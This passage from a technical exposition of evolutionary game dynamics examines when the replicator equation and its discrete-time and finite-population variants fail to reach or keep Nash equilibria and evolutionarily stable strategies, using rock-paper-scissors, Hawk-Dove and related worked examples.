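With two strategies this cannot happen, and the ESSs are exactly the asymptotically stable rest points. The same is true with any number of strategies if both players always receive the same payoff. In that case the average payoff never falls along a path, and the ESSs are its strict local maxima.

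### Rock, paper, scissors

Some games have no ESS at all, and a population may then never settle down. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay w > 0, a loss −1 and a tie 0:

| Payoff to | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | w |
| Paper | w | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | w | 0 |

Whatever w is, the only Nash equilibrium is one third of each. The product V = x₁x₂x₃ tells us whether the population approaches it. The three payoffs add up to w − 1, and the average payoff is (w − 1)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁), so

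dV/dt = V(w − 1)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)).

The last factor is half the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It is positive except at the equilibrium, where V has its maximum. Away from the equilibrium, whether V rises, falls or stays constant therefore depends on the sign of w − 1, which is also the sign of the payoff matrix's determinant, w³ − 1.

If w > 1, V rises, and every path with all strategies present converges to the equilibrium, which is an ESS.

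If w = 1, V is constant and every path other than the equilibrium is a closed orbit around it, so the equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable. Even in this case, the paths spiral outwards if generations are separate. The time average over a closed orbit is the Nash equilibrium. After one full turn, each ln xᵢ returns to its starting value, so each strategy's payoff minus the population average averages zero over the turn. All strategies then earn the same against the time-averaged state, so that state is the interior equilibrium.

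If w < 1, V falls towards zero, and the population approaches the boundary in ever wider turns. It is nearly all Rock for a while, then nearly all Paper, then nearly all Scissors, then Rock again, and each stay is longer than the last. In one of Hofbauer and Sigmund's examples, w = 0.55. Scissors then decline at a rate of 1 while nearly everyone plays Rock, but recover at a rate of only 0.55 once Paper has taken over. The recovery takes about 1.8 times as long as the decline, so each stay lasts about 1.8 times as long as the one before. Even the time averages do not converge, but keep circling the equilibrium along a triangle.

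A game can therefore have a single Nash equilibrium that the population never reaches unless it starts there. This is consistent with claim (c), which applies only to paths that converge.

When wins and losses differ between strategies, the determinant is the product of the three winning payoffs minus the product of the three losses. Zeeman proved that its sign still separates the three cases. The ESS test no longer separates them, as a family of games discussed by Szabó and Fáth shows. One game in the family has the payoff rows (0, −3, 4), (6, 0, −4) and (−2, 3, 0). Its determinant is 4 × 6 × 3 − 3 × 4 × 2 = 48, so the equilibrium (18/59, 20/59, 21/59) attracts every path with all strategies present. But the equilibrium is not an ESS, because mutants who always play strategy 3 earn 0 against each other, while residents earn −8/59 against these mutants.

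### Four strategies

With three strategies, closed orbits occur only in borderline cases such as w = 1, and then in whole families, so there is never an isolated closed orbit that attracts the paths around it. Such an orbit can occur with four strategies, as in an example Zeeman credits to Sigmund and coworkers. The four strategies form a circle, and each earns 1 against the next one, ε against the one opposite, and 0 otherwise. If ε is zero or slightly positive, every path with all strategies present converges to a quarter of each. If ε is slightly negative, this state is still the only Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable, and an attracting closed orbit appears around it and grows as ε falls.

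Zeeman did not know whether more complicated attractors were possible. On a strange attractor, paths that start almost together separate exponentially, so a tiny error in the initial shares eventually ruins any forecast. This cannot happen with three strategies, because the state space is then two-dimensional and paths cannot cross. *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* presents strong numerical evidence of a strange attractor in a game with four strategies. Proofs are much harder to obtain, but *Persistent Strange Attractors in 3D Polymatrix Replicators* (2021) gives one for a related equation, in which the population consists of several groups.

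### Can any other process always reach equilibrium?

Rules other than the replicator equation can also fail to reach equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a result for single populations that covers every rule under which the population always moves towards better replies to its current state. For any one game with a unique equilibrium, some rule of this kind leads there, but no such rule that varies continuously with the payoffs works for every game. There are families of games, each with a unique interior equilibrium, in which any such continuous rule leaves whole regions of starting points that do not lead to it.

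Games with separate roles raise the same problem. In the two-population replicator equation, in which owners of a territory meet only intruders, for example, the asymptotically stable rest points are exactly the strict equilibria. A mixed equilibrium therefore never attracts. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced such failures to a lack of information. They call a process uncoupled if the way each player adjusts may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of others. The players need not be rational or even try to improve their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled process converges to equilibrium in all games, even among games with only one equilibrium. (They count a process as convergent only if all eigenvalues at the equilibrium have negative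 real parts.)

Their simplest example has three players in a circle, each with two strategies. Each player wants to differ from the next one, and gets about 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, player 1 must randomise so that player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, is indifferent between its two strategies. Player 1's equilibrium probability therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own.

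In the game where every success pays exactly 1, all three probabilities are 1/2 in equilibrium. For any y close to 1/2, a small change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to (y, 1/2, 1/2). A process that converges in the new game must be at rest there. Player 1 does not react to player 3's payoffs, so player 1's probability is also at rest at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game. Hence a small change in player 1's probability from 1/2, with the other two fixed at 1/2, does not affect its rate of change. The same holds for the other two players, so the diagonal of the Jacobian at the original equilibrium is zero. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

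Uncoupled processes do converge in some classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games. The theorem also does not apply directly to a single population, whose members all share one payoff matrix and so know each other's payoffs. And it assumes that the process tracks only the players' current strategies. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that uncoupled versions of the replicator equation can converge to mixed equilibria if players also track auxiliary quantities.

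In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction on information. They allowed any deterministic process that is continuous in the state and leaves every Nash equilibrium at rest. For convergence, they required a continuous function that falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. They found a two-player game with three strategies each for which no allowed process converges in this sense. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. If such a function existed, the process would carry the whole state space into a thin ring around the loop. A continuous process cannot do this, because the ring has a hole and the state space does not.

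This still allows processes that always end at an equilibrium. For example, on a disc whose rim consists of equilibria, every point inside could move straight across until it stops at the rim. Every path then ends at an equilibrium, but the process fails the definition, because a path that starts next to one point of the rim and ends at another cannot go steadily downhill if both points have the same height. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, stress that the proof needs both this demanding definition and a game with a continuum of equilibria, which almost no game has. If a process only has to end at some equilibrium from every starting point, a trivial one works for every game by moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium.

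But somebody must first find the equilibrium. No known algorithm does this efficiently for all games, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every process that always converges has the same problem, so that computing even its next step would take too long in large games. They proved this for two families of such processes, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, but the general conjecture is open.

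*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) extends the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, states at which no player could gain more than a small amount, up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The extension holds for a non-negligible set of games, though according to the 2023 paper it assumes that every approximate equilibrium is a rest point. The theorem does not apply to random processes. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although this can take exponentially long.

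## Discrete time: the same rest points, with less stability

Many populations change in steps instead of continuously. Annual plants set seed once a year, for example, and people may revise their behaviour only after a round of results comes in. This section keeps the infinite, well-mixed population but replaces continuous time with discrete time. Almost all of the folk theorem still holds, but claim (e), that every ESS is asymptotically stable, can fail.

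### Three maps with one limit

*On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three discrete-time models that all approach the replicator equation as the time step gets shorter. Here uᵢ is the payoff (Ax)ᵢ to strategy i, ū is the population's average payoff x·Ax, δ is the length of a step, and xᵢ′ is the share of strategy i after that step.

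- Reproduction by generations: xᵢ′ = xᵢ(1 + δuᵢ)/(1 + δū)
- Proportional imitation: xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū)
- Exponential weights: xᵢ′ = xᵢ exp(δuᵢ)/(x₁exp(δu₁) + … + xₙexp(δuₙ))

In the first model, a user of strategy i leaves δuᵢ additional individuals per generation, and the denominator converts the numbers of individuals back into shares. The second is the imitation rule from which we derived the replicator equation, except that all switches within a step depend on the payoffs at the start of the step. In the third, which comes from machine learning, each strategy has a score that adds up its past payoffs, and players choose each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For small δ, all three change the share of strategy i by about δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

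The three maps have the same rest points as the replicator equation, whatever the step. Each map multiplies xᵢ by a growth factor, and a state is a rest point only if this factor is 1 for every strategy in use. For the first two maps, this means uᵢ = ū. For the third, exp(δuᵢ) must be the same for every strategy in use, so their payoffs must again be equal. Claim (a) therefore holds for all three maps.

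Claims (b) to (d) hold too. Near a strict equilibrium, the strategy that nearly everyone uses has the largest growth factor, so the combined share of the others shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every step. Near a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, the highest-payoff strategy among those absent at the rest point has a growth factor that exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, so any path on which it is present must leave the neighbourhood. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the folk theorem holds for the generational map. The argument also covers the other two maps, provided the imitation step is short enough that no strategy can vanish in a single step.

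### Overshooting with two strategies

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied a game in which players gain by choosing the less crowded of two strategies. In one of their cases the payoffs are:

| Payoff to | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0 |

If x is the share of A, then A earns 0.45(1 − x) and B earns 0.55x, so A's advantage is simply 0.45 − x. The equilibrium p = 0.45 is an ESS, and under the replicator equation every population that contains both strategies converges to it. Here is what happens to the share of A if δ = 10 and the population starts at 20%:

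| Step | Generations | Imitation | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 42% | 24% | 13% |
| 3 | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| 4 | 45% | 22% | 11% |
| Long run | 45% | alternates between 22% and 62% | alternates between 11% and 79% |

The slope of each map at p explains the difference, because one step multiplies a small distance from p by this slope. For imitation and exponential weights, the slope is

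1 − δp(1 − p) = 1 − 0.2475δ.

At δ = 2 the slope is about 0.5, so each step halves the distance. At δ = 6 it is about −0.5. The population then jumps to the other side of the equilibrium, but lands closer to it than before. Once δ exceeds 2/(p(1 − p)), about 8.08, the slope is below −1 and each jump lands further away, so the ESS repels. (A figure caption in the paper misprints this threshold as 22/9.)

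For the generational map, the slope at p is 1/(1 + 0.2475δ), which lies between 0 and 1 for every δ. To see why this map is so much steadier, we can rewrite it as

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + [δ/(1 + δū)] xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

This is the imitation map with a step of δ/(1 + δū) in place of δ. A larger δ makes successful individuals leave more offspring, but it also enlarges the total population, which limits their offspring's share of it. At the equilibrium ū is 0.2475, so the effective step stays below 1/0.2475, or about 4.04, which is half the threshold. As δ goes to infinity, the generational map takes any mixed population to p in a single step.

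This holds beyond the example. Losert and Akin (1983), in *Dynamics of Games and Genes*, proved that the generational map is one-to-one for any number of strategies, meaning that two different populations never have the same successor. With two strategies, a continuous one-to-one map that leaves 0 and 1 in place must be increasing. A population below an equilibrium therefore stays below it, and every path converges. When payoffs come from pairwise encounters, overshooting in discrete time requires at least three strategies.

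Exponential weights have no such limit, because they multiply the odds x/(1 − x) by exp(δ(p − x)), which has no upper bound as δ grows. If the step is long enough, almost everyone switches to the less crowded strategy, which then becomes the crowded one.

A step of 8 is very long for imitation. Suppose each member looks at one other member per step and copies a better strategy with probability δ times the difference in payoff. The difference can be almost 0.55 and a probability cannot exceed 1, so δ can be at most about 1.8. The slope at p is then at least 0.55, so the population approaches the equilibrium without overshooting. The equilibrium becomes unstable only if members compare themselves with several others before the payoffs change.

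### From alternation to chaos

Just above the threshold, the population alternates between two states, as in the table. As δ increases further, this cycle becomes unstable too, and a cycle of four steps replaces it, then one of eight, and so on. The second of these period doublings comes at about δ = 10.5 for imitation and about 25 for exponential weights. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found cycles of three steps at about 12.5 for imitation and about 55.5 for exponential weights.

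By Sharkovsky's theorem, a continuous map of an interval that has a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that such a map is also chaotic, in the sense that it has an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely often.

A cycle of three exists if some path rises in its first step and is below its starting point after the third. Under imitation with δ = 13, a population that starts with 24.2% A meets this condition, going to 73.8%, then 1.4%, then 9.3%. The steps cannot be much longer, because above δ = 13.2 some shares would become negative. This limit keeps the equilibrium stable under imitation if p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, since even the longest possible step is too short to destabilise it. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved chaos for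 p between about 0.444 and 0.556.

With exponential weights, the step size δ has no upper limit, and long enough steps lead to chaos for every p except 1/2. Each step changes the logarithm of the odds by δ(p − x), so the share of A after three steps is below its starting point exactly when the first three shares average more than p. If p = 0.45 and the share starts at 40%, a step of 67 is long enough to raise the next share above 95%. The first three shares then average more than 45% whatever the third one is, so the share after three steps is below 40%. This argument fails for p = 1/2, where almost every path ends up alternating between two states equally far from 1/2 if δ > 8.

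*Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics* (2017) concludes that where chaos appears, Nash equilibria and ESSs no longer determine the outcome of a game. For exponential weights this is only partly true, because the equilibrium still determines the long-run average. The share falls whenever it is above p and rises whenever it is below, so the log-odds stay within fixed bounds. Their total change, which is δ times the sum of the differences p − x over all steps, is therefore bounded, and the average difference tends to zero. In the table, the two shares under exponential weights, 11% and 79%, average to the equilibrium share of 45%. Under imitation the average need not equal p, and the two shares average only 42%.

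*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) examines what else one can predict about exponential weights. The long-run average of a quantity equals its equilibrium value if the quantity depends linearly on the shares, as the payoff of a single strategy does, but may differ otherwise. In the game above, the population's average payoff is x(1 − x), and its long-run mean is below the equilibrium value by the variance of x. At δ = 10 the mean is 0.134 instead of 0.2475, so the oscillation reduces the average payoff by almost half.

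Bielawski and colleagues also show that chaos in Li and Yorke's sense need not affect a typical path. If p is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and the step is long enough, almost every starting state leads to a cycle of n steps. For p = 0.45 = 9/20, the cycle has 20 steps. There is still an uncountable set of chaotic starting states, but a randomly chosen starting state has zero probability of being in it. At other parameter values, their numerical evidence indicates that typical paths wander irregularly. With p = 0.3868 and δ = 26, the map has two attracting cycles, one of four steps and one of six, and which one the population follows depends on its starting state.

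### Rock, paper, scissors in generations

With three strategies, even the generational map can turn an ESS into a repeller. It is convenient to divide the numerator and denominator by δ and write the map as

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(c + uᵢ)/(c + ū), with c = 1/δ.

The constant c is a background payoff that everyone receives regardless of the game, and it must be large enough to keep every c + uᵢ positive. Increasing c has the same effect as shortening the time step.

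Near an interior rest point, the eigenvalues of the replicator equation's Jacobian determine which steps are safe. If λ is such an eigenvalue, one step multiplies the corresponding departure from the rest point by 1 + hλ. Here h is δ for imitation and exponential weights, and 1/(c + ū) for generations. The rest point attracts nearby paths if the absolute value of 1 + hλ is below 1 for every eigenvalue. For an eigenvalue −a + bi with a > 0, this requires

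h < 2a/(a² + b²).

The number b is the speed at which paths circle the rest point. Each step follows the path's current direction in a straight line, so a long step on a tight curve lands outside the curve. The faster the rotation relative to the inward pull, the shorter the steps must be.

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, equal thirds is an ESS because a win adds more than a loss subtracts. The eigenvalues there are (−1 ± 3√3 i)/6, so stability requires h < 3/7. Since ū = 1/3 at the equilibrium, this means c > 2. The growth factors are positive for any c above 1, so when the background payoff c is between 1 and 2, the population spirals away from an ESS, which refutes claim (e) for discrete time.

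The result also shows that payoff invariance fails for the generational map, since adding 1 to all payoffs can turn a repelling equilibrium into an attracting one. Weissing (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability and Dynamic Stability in a Class of Evolutionary Normal Form Games*, showed that a suitable transformation of the payoffs can stabilise or destabilise every ESS of a rock-paper-scissors game. Added constants have no effect on imitation and exponential weights, which depend only on payoff differences. But multiplying all payoffs by 10 has the same effect on them as making the step ten times as long, so the choice of payoff units can affect stability.

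Weissing also found attracting closed curves, which cannot occur under the replicator equation with three strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund give an example with the payoff rows (0, 4, −2), (−2, 0, 4) and (13.75, −11.75, 0). The equilibrium again has one third of each strategy, and in continuous time it attracts every path with all strategies present. In the generational map, it attracts nearby paths only if c exceeds 13.75. At c = 13, the population moves away from the equilibrium and ends up circling on a closed curve between the equilibrium and the boundary.

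In zero-sum games, no background payoff is large enough to make an interior equilibrium stable under the generational map. The eigenvalues there are purely imaginary in continuous time, so those of the map have the form 1 + hbi, with absolute value greater than 1 for every positive h. Akin and Losert (1984), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*, proved that interior equilibria of these games repel all other paths under the map, not only nearby ones.

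The function P(x) = x₁^p₁ × … × xₙ^pₙ, which served to prove claim (e), gives a short proof. In a zero-sum game ū is always zero, and an interior equilibrium p earns p·Ax = 0 against every x. In one step, ln P therefore changes by

p₁ln(1 + u₁/c) + … + pₙln(1 + uₙ/c) ≤ ln(1 + p·Ax/c) = 0.

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. Equality requires all payoffs to be equal, which happens only at an equilibrium. P has its maximum at p and falls at every step, so the population never returns to p. A larger c slows the outward drift but does not stop it.

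### How a dominated strategy survives

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, earns more against every population. Under the replicator equation, such a strategy dies out whenever all strategies are present at the start. Suppose that the mixed strategy q always earns at least ε more than the pure strategy j. Then

q₁ln x₁ + … + qₙln xₙ − ln xⱼ

rises at a rate of q·Ax − (Ax)ⱼ ≥ ε. The terms before ln xⱼ are never positive, so ln xⱼ must fall without limit.

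Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, showed that this fails with separate generations. They added a fourth strategy, D, to a version of rock-paper-scissors:

| Payoff to | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.35 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2.35 |
| C | 2.35 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An equal mixture of A, B and C earns about 1.117 against each of these three strategies, which is more than D earns against them. Against D, each of the other three also earns more than D does. D is therefore never a best reply. Yet in the generational map without a background payoff, D survives from every starting state in which it is present, except those in which A, B and C have equal shares.

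If D is rare, the other three strategies play rock-paper-scissors and spiral outwards, towards states in which at least one of them is nearly absent. In those states the average payoff is only about 1 when nearly everyone plays A, and at most 1.0875 when two strategies share the population. D earns 1.1, which is more than the average, so it spreads. Some other strategy always earns more than D, but near the boundary that strategy is rare, and a different one takes its place before it can push D out.

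Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, explains D's survival by the concavity of the logarithm, which also makes zero-sum equilibria repel. Growth factors multiply over generations, so long-run growth depends on the average of ln(c + uᵢ) rather than the average payoff. A strategy whose payoff fluctuates therefore grows more slowly than one with a steady payoff of the same average. When nearly everyone plays A, the growth factors of A, B and C are about 1, 0 and 2.35. Their mean is above 1.1, but their product is close to zero, while D's growth factor is a steady 1.1. Similarly, an investor who gains 135% one year and loses nearly everything the next ends up with almost nothing.

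Cabrales and Sobel (1992), in *On the limit points of discrete selection dynamics*, replied that the result depends on the length of the step. If c is large, ln(c + uᵢ) is almost linear over the range of possible payoffs, so fluctuations in uᵢ barely lower its average, and the higher average payoff wins. In Dekel and Scotchmer's game, a background payoff of 27 guarantees that D dies out. For any given game, a large enough c eliminates all strictly dominated strategies, but no value of c is large enough for every game. A dominated strategy can survive, for example, because the dominating mixture earns only slightly more on average and fluctuates widely.

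Exponential weights eliminate dominated strategies for every step length. In one step, the logarithm of a share changes by δuᵢ plus a term that is the same for all strategies. This change is linear in the payoff, so the continuous-time argument still applies. Exponential weights are therefore more reliable at eliminating dominated strategies, even though they are the most prone to chaos in the two-strategy game. Avoiding chaos does not imply eliminating dominated strategies, or vice versa.

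Dekel and Scotchmer also found that whether dominated strategies survive depends on what offspring inherit. If parents can pass on mixed strategies and all of these are present at the start, dominated strategies disappear even without a background payoff, because some individuals play the dominating mixture themselves and suffer less from its fluctuations. Individuals who always play the best reply to the previous generation need not drive out a dominated strategy, because in a population that keeps cycling, that reply can be a poor one against the current generation. Shorter periods do not prevent this kind of survival.

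### How short a step must be

Over a fixed span of time, all three maps approximate the replicator equation as closely as desired if the steps are short enough. Over unlimited time, whether small errors add up depends on the rest point. If every eigenvalue at a rest point has a negative real part, a short enough step satisfies h < 2a/(a² + b²) for all of them and restores stability. Weissing states that, similarly, every ESS is stable under the generational map if selection is weak enough. Equilibria surrounded by closed orbits have no inward pull to offset the errors, so no step is short enough to make them stable.

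Overlapping generations can take the place of a large background payoff. Viossat cites a model by Jonas Björnerstedt and colleagues in which part of each generation lives on into the next. For any given game, enough overlap eliminates dominated strategies. (On a lattice, too, it makes a difference whether all individuals revise their strategies at the same moment or one after another.)

Even with a short step, the outcome still depends on the starting state. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a condition on payoffs that identifies a region of starting states from which the replicator equation converges to a particular pure equilibrium. For each state in the region, exponential weights converge to the same equilibrium if the step is short enough, and the paper gives explicit bounds on the step. The condition is sufficient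 but not necessary, and the share of the equilibrium's basin of attraction that it covers shrinks rapidly as the number of strategies grows.

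## Finite populations: how small numbers change payoffs and invasion

In a population of five Hawks and five Doves, a Hawk can meet four Hawks and five Doves, while a Dove can meet five Hawks and four Doves. The two types face different mixes of opponents even though pairing is random, because no individual meets itself. This difference vanishes in an infinite population, but in a small one it can allow invasion of a strict Nash equilibrium or prevent invasion of a state that is not an equilibrium.

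To isolate the effect of small numbers on payoffs, we ignore chance in reproduction for now. Each member plays everyone else once, and the strategy with the higher average payoff gains members.

### Payoffs without self-interaction

Suppose that i of the N members use strategy A and the rest use B, with these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | b |
| B | c | d |

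A user of A meets i − 1 other users of A and N − i users of B. A user of B meets i users of A and N − i − 1 other users of B. Their average payoffs are therefore

- for A: [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1)
- for B: [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1)

Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, compare the two strategies on this basis. Multiplied by N − 1, A's advantage over B is

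i(a − c) + (N − i)(b − d) − (a − d).

Without the final term, this would be N times A's advantage in an infinite population with the same shares. The final term appears because each user of A misses an encounter worth a, and each user of B misses one worth d. Small populations thus favour the strategy that earns less against itself. The other terms grow with N but this one does not, so it matters most when the population is small or the two strategies earn nearly the same.

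In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1. Strategy A earns more than B against either opponent, so universal A is the only Nash equilibrium. But everyone earns about 3 against a user of A and about 1 against a user of B, and because players don't meet themselves, a user of A has one fewer A partner than a user of B does. In populations of up to 21, B earns more at every mix. In populations of 22 to 100, whichever strategy nearly everyone uses earns more. A earns more at every mix only in populations of 102 or more. In a population of 20, any mix of the two strategies therefore ends at universal B, which is not a Nash equilibrium, so claims (c) and (d) of the folk theorem fail.

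Payoff invariance holds only in part in a finite population. Adding one constant to all four payoffs still leaves the difference between the strategies unchanged, but adding a different constant to each column does not. Suppose that a donor pays 10 to anybody who meets a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would change nothing in an infinite population. In a population of four, a cooperator meets one more defector than a defector does, so with the payment cooperators earn more in every mix of the two strategies. For example, with three cooperators and one defector, each cooperator collects 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 and the defector collects 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.

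### Invasion by a single mutant

When a single mutant uses A and everyone else uses B, the mutant earns b. Each resident meets the mutant once and other residents N − 2 times, so residents earn [c + d(N − 2)]/(N − 1) on average. The mutant earns more than they do if

(N − 2)(b − d) + (b − c) > 0.

Whether B is a Nash equilibrium depends on b − d, the mutant's payoff against a resident minus a resident's payoff against another resident. In a population of two, the mutant and the resident play only each other, so only b − c determines which of them earns more. That comparison between opponents in the same encounter is not part of Nash's definition.

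The two differences can have opposite signs. In game 1 below, b = 1.1, c = 3 and d = 1, so B is not a Nash equilibrium. In game 2, b = 0.9, c = −3 and d = 1, so B is a strict equilibrium if A and B are the only strategies.

| Population size | Game 1: residents' payoff (mutant earns 1.1) | Game 2: residents' payoff (mutant earns 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.222 | 0.556 |
| 20 | 1.105 | 0.789 |
| 22 | 1.095 | 0.810 |
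| 40 | 1.051 | 0.897 |
| 42 | 1.049 | 0.902 |

In game 1, residents earn more than the mutant in every population of up to 20, the same at 21, and less from 22 on. In game 2, the mutant invades a strict equilibrium in every population of up to 40, so claim (b) fails as well. Claim (e) also fails, because every strict equilibrium is an ESS.

### Spite and relative payoff

The invasion condition can also be written as

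d − b < (d − c)/(N − 1).

The left side is the payoff the mutant loses by not conforming, and the right side is the payoff each resident loses on average because the mutant is present. In game 2 with ten members, the mutant loses 0.1 and each resident loses 0.44, so the mutant ends up with a higher payoff than the residents. Biologists call such behaviour spite, and William Hamilton pointed out around 1970 that selection could favour it in small populations. As N grows, the same total damage is spread over more residents, until each loses less than the mutant does. In game 1, the mutant gains 0.1 by deviating, but in a population of ten it also raises each resident's payoff by 0.22, so it ends up with a lower payoff than the residents.

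In a Stag Hunt with only three players, switching from stag to hare can be an act of spite, because it lowers everyone's payoff but leaves the switcher ahead of the others. If all three hunt stag, each earns 3. If one switches to hare, that player earns 2, while the other two can catch a stag only with each other and average 1.5.

Mark Schaffer built a definition of evolutionary stability on relative payoff in 1988. A strategy is an ESS for a population of N if no single mutant earns more than the residents, and if mutants earn less than the residents when there are several of them, up to some specified number. (Resisting invasion does not rule out replacement by chance, as Molina and Earn (2021) explain, so later definitions add a condition on that.)

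Schaffer's condition on single mutants is a Nash condition for a different game. A mutant fails to earn more than the residents exactly when

b − c/(N − 1) ≤ d − d/(N − 1).

Each side of the condition is a player's own payoff minus a fraction 1/(N − 1) of the opponent's. A strategy, pure or mixed, therefore satisfies the condition if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players receive this difference instead of their original payoff. Every symmetric game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium, so for every N there is at least one strategy that no single mutant can beat. As N goes to infinity, the fraction goes to zero and the payoffs approach those of the original game.

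Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, shows that Schaffer's correction can matter however large the population is. In the paper's counterexample, residents earn 2 against each other and 0 against mutants, while mutants earn 2 against residents and −1 against each other. The residents' strategy is an ESS by the original definition, because mutants do as well as residents do against residents but worse than residents do against mutants. But a single mutant meets only residents and earns exactly 2, while the residents, who sometimes meet the mutant, average slightly less. Mutants earn more than residents until there are three mutants, when both types earn the same.

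Even in a population of a million, three mutants can make an invasion possible. In Neill's example, two kinds of mutant have the same payoffs and earn 1,000 against each other. A few survivors of one kind allow the other to invade, and together they drive out the residents. To resist any fixed number of mutants once the population is large enough, a strategy must be a Nash equilibrium and meet two further conditions against each mutant that does as well against residents as residents do. When a resident meets such a mutant, the resident must earn more than the mutant, and at least as much as two such mutants earn against each other.

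### Strategies that no opponent can beat

In a population of two, players effectively receive their own payoff minus their opponent's full payoff. Chalub and Souza (2025) study this case in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*. They call a strategy insuperable if an opponent can never earn more than the player who uses it. With two strategies, A is insuperable if b ≥ c. The payoff each strategy earns against itself doesn't matter, because two players with the same strategy always tie.

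Chalub and Souza prove that every symmetric game has an insuperable strategy, using a standard result on linear inequalities. The existence theorem for Nash equilibria gives another proof, because the insuperable strategies are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria of the game of payoff differences. That game is zero-sum, and it can look nothing like the original, as one of their examples shows:

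| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Strategy 3 earns the most against every opponent, so it is the only Nash equilibrium. But when it meets strategy 1, it earns 3 and strategy 1 earns 4. In the other two pairings, strategy 2 earns more than strategy 1, and strategy 3 earns more than strategy 2. The difference is 1 in all three pairings, so the game whose payoffs are these differences is rock-paper-scissors, and the only insuperable strategy is to play each with probability 1/3.

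Relative and absolute success can also diverge in larger groups. Suppose each member of a population can contribute 1 to a common fund, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all N members. If r is greater than N, contributors get back more than they put in, so contributing is the best choice whatever the others do. But non-contributors receive the same share and keep their 1, so they always end up 1 ahead of the contributors. If reproduction depends on who has more, non-contributors spread.

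In Hawk-Dove, Hawk is insuperable however damaging fights are, since a Hawk ties with another Hawk and beats a Dove. Chalub and Souza conclude that small populations select for violence. They acknowledge that evidence on aggression and population size is scarce, and that members of small populations are often close relatives, which tends to make them less aggressive.

### Hawks and Doves in a population of ten

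With the Hawk-Dove payoffs used so far (−1 and 2 for a Hawk, 0 and 1 for a Dove), the Hawks' advantage with i Hawks among N members, multiplied by N − 1, is N + 2 − 2i. Hawks and Doves earn the same when i = N/2 + 1. In a population of ten, the balance is therefore at six Hawks instead of five:

| Hawks among ten | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/9 | 4/9 |
| 6 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
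| 7 | 0 | 2/9 |

The state with half Hawks is the game's Nash equilibrium, yet a population of ten does not stay there, because Hawks earn more. So even claim (a), that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, fails for mixed equilibria. (It still holds for pure ones, since there is nobody else to copy.)

If N is odd, the number of Hawks at which the two types would earn the same is not a whole number. In a population of eleven, it is 6.5. Hawks earn more when there are six of them and Doves earn more when there are seven, so the population moves back and forth between six and seven Hawks. In a population of three, it is 2.5, so Hawks earn more whether there are one or two of them, and Doves disappear.

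In a finite population, unlike an infinite one, it matters whether half the members always play Hawk or everyone plays Hawk half the time. If all members of a population of ten play Hawk with probability 1/2, a mutant who always plays Hawk earns 0.5 and the residents earn 0.39. John Riley and William Vickery had found such invasions before Schaffer proposed his definition. Subtracting a ninth of the opponent's payoff from each player's own gives a new Hawk-Dove game whose equilibrium probability of playing Hawk is 5/8. A single mutant of any kind ties with residents who play this strategy, and two or more identical mutants earn less than the residents. In a population of N members, with N at least 4, the equilibrium probability is N/(2(N − 2)). This fits Schaffer's conclusion, which Neill quotes, that members of smaller populations should play Hawk more often and that the difference disappears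 as the population grows.

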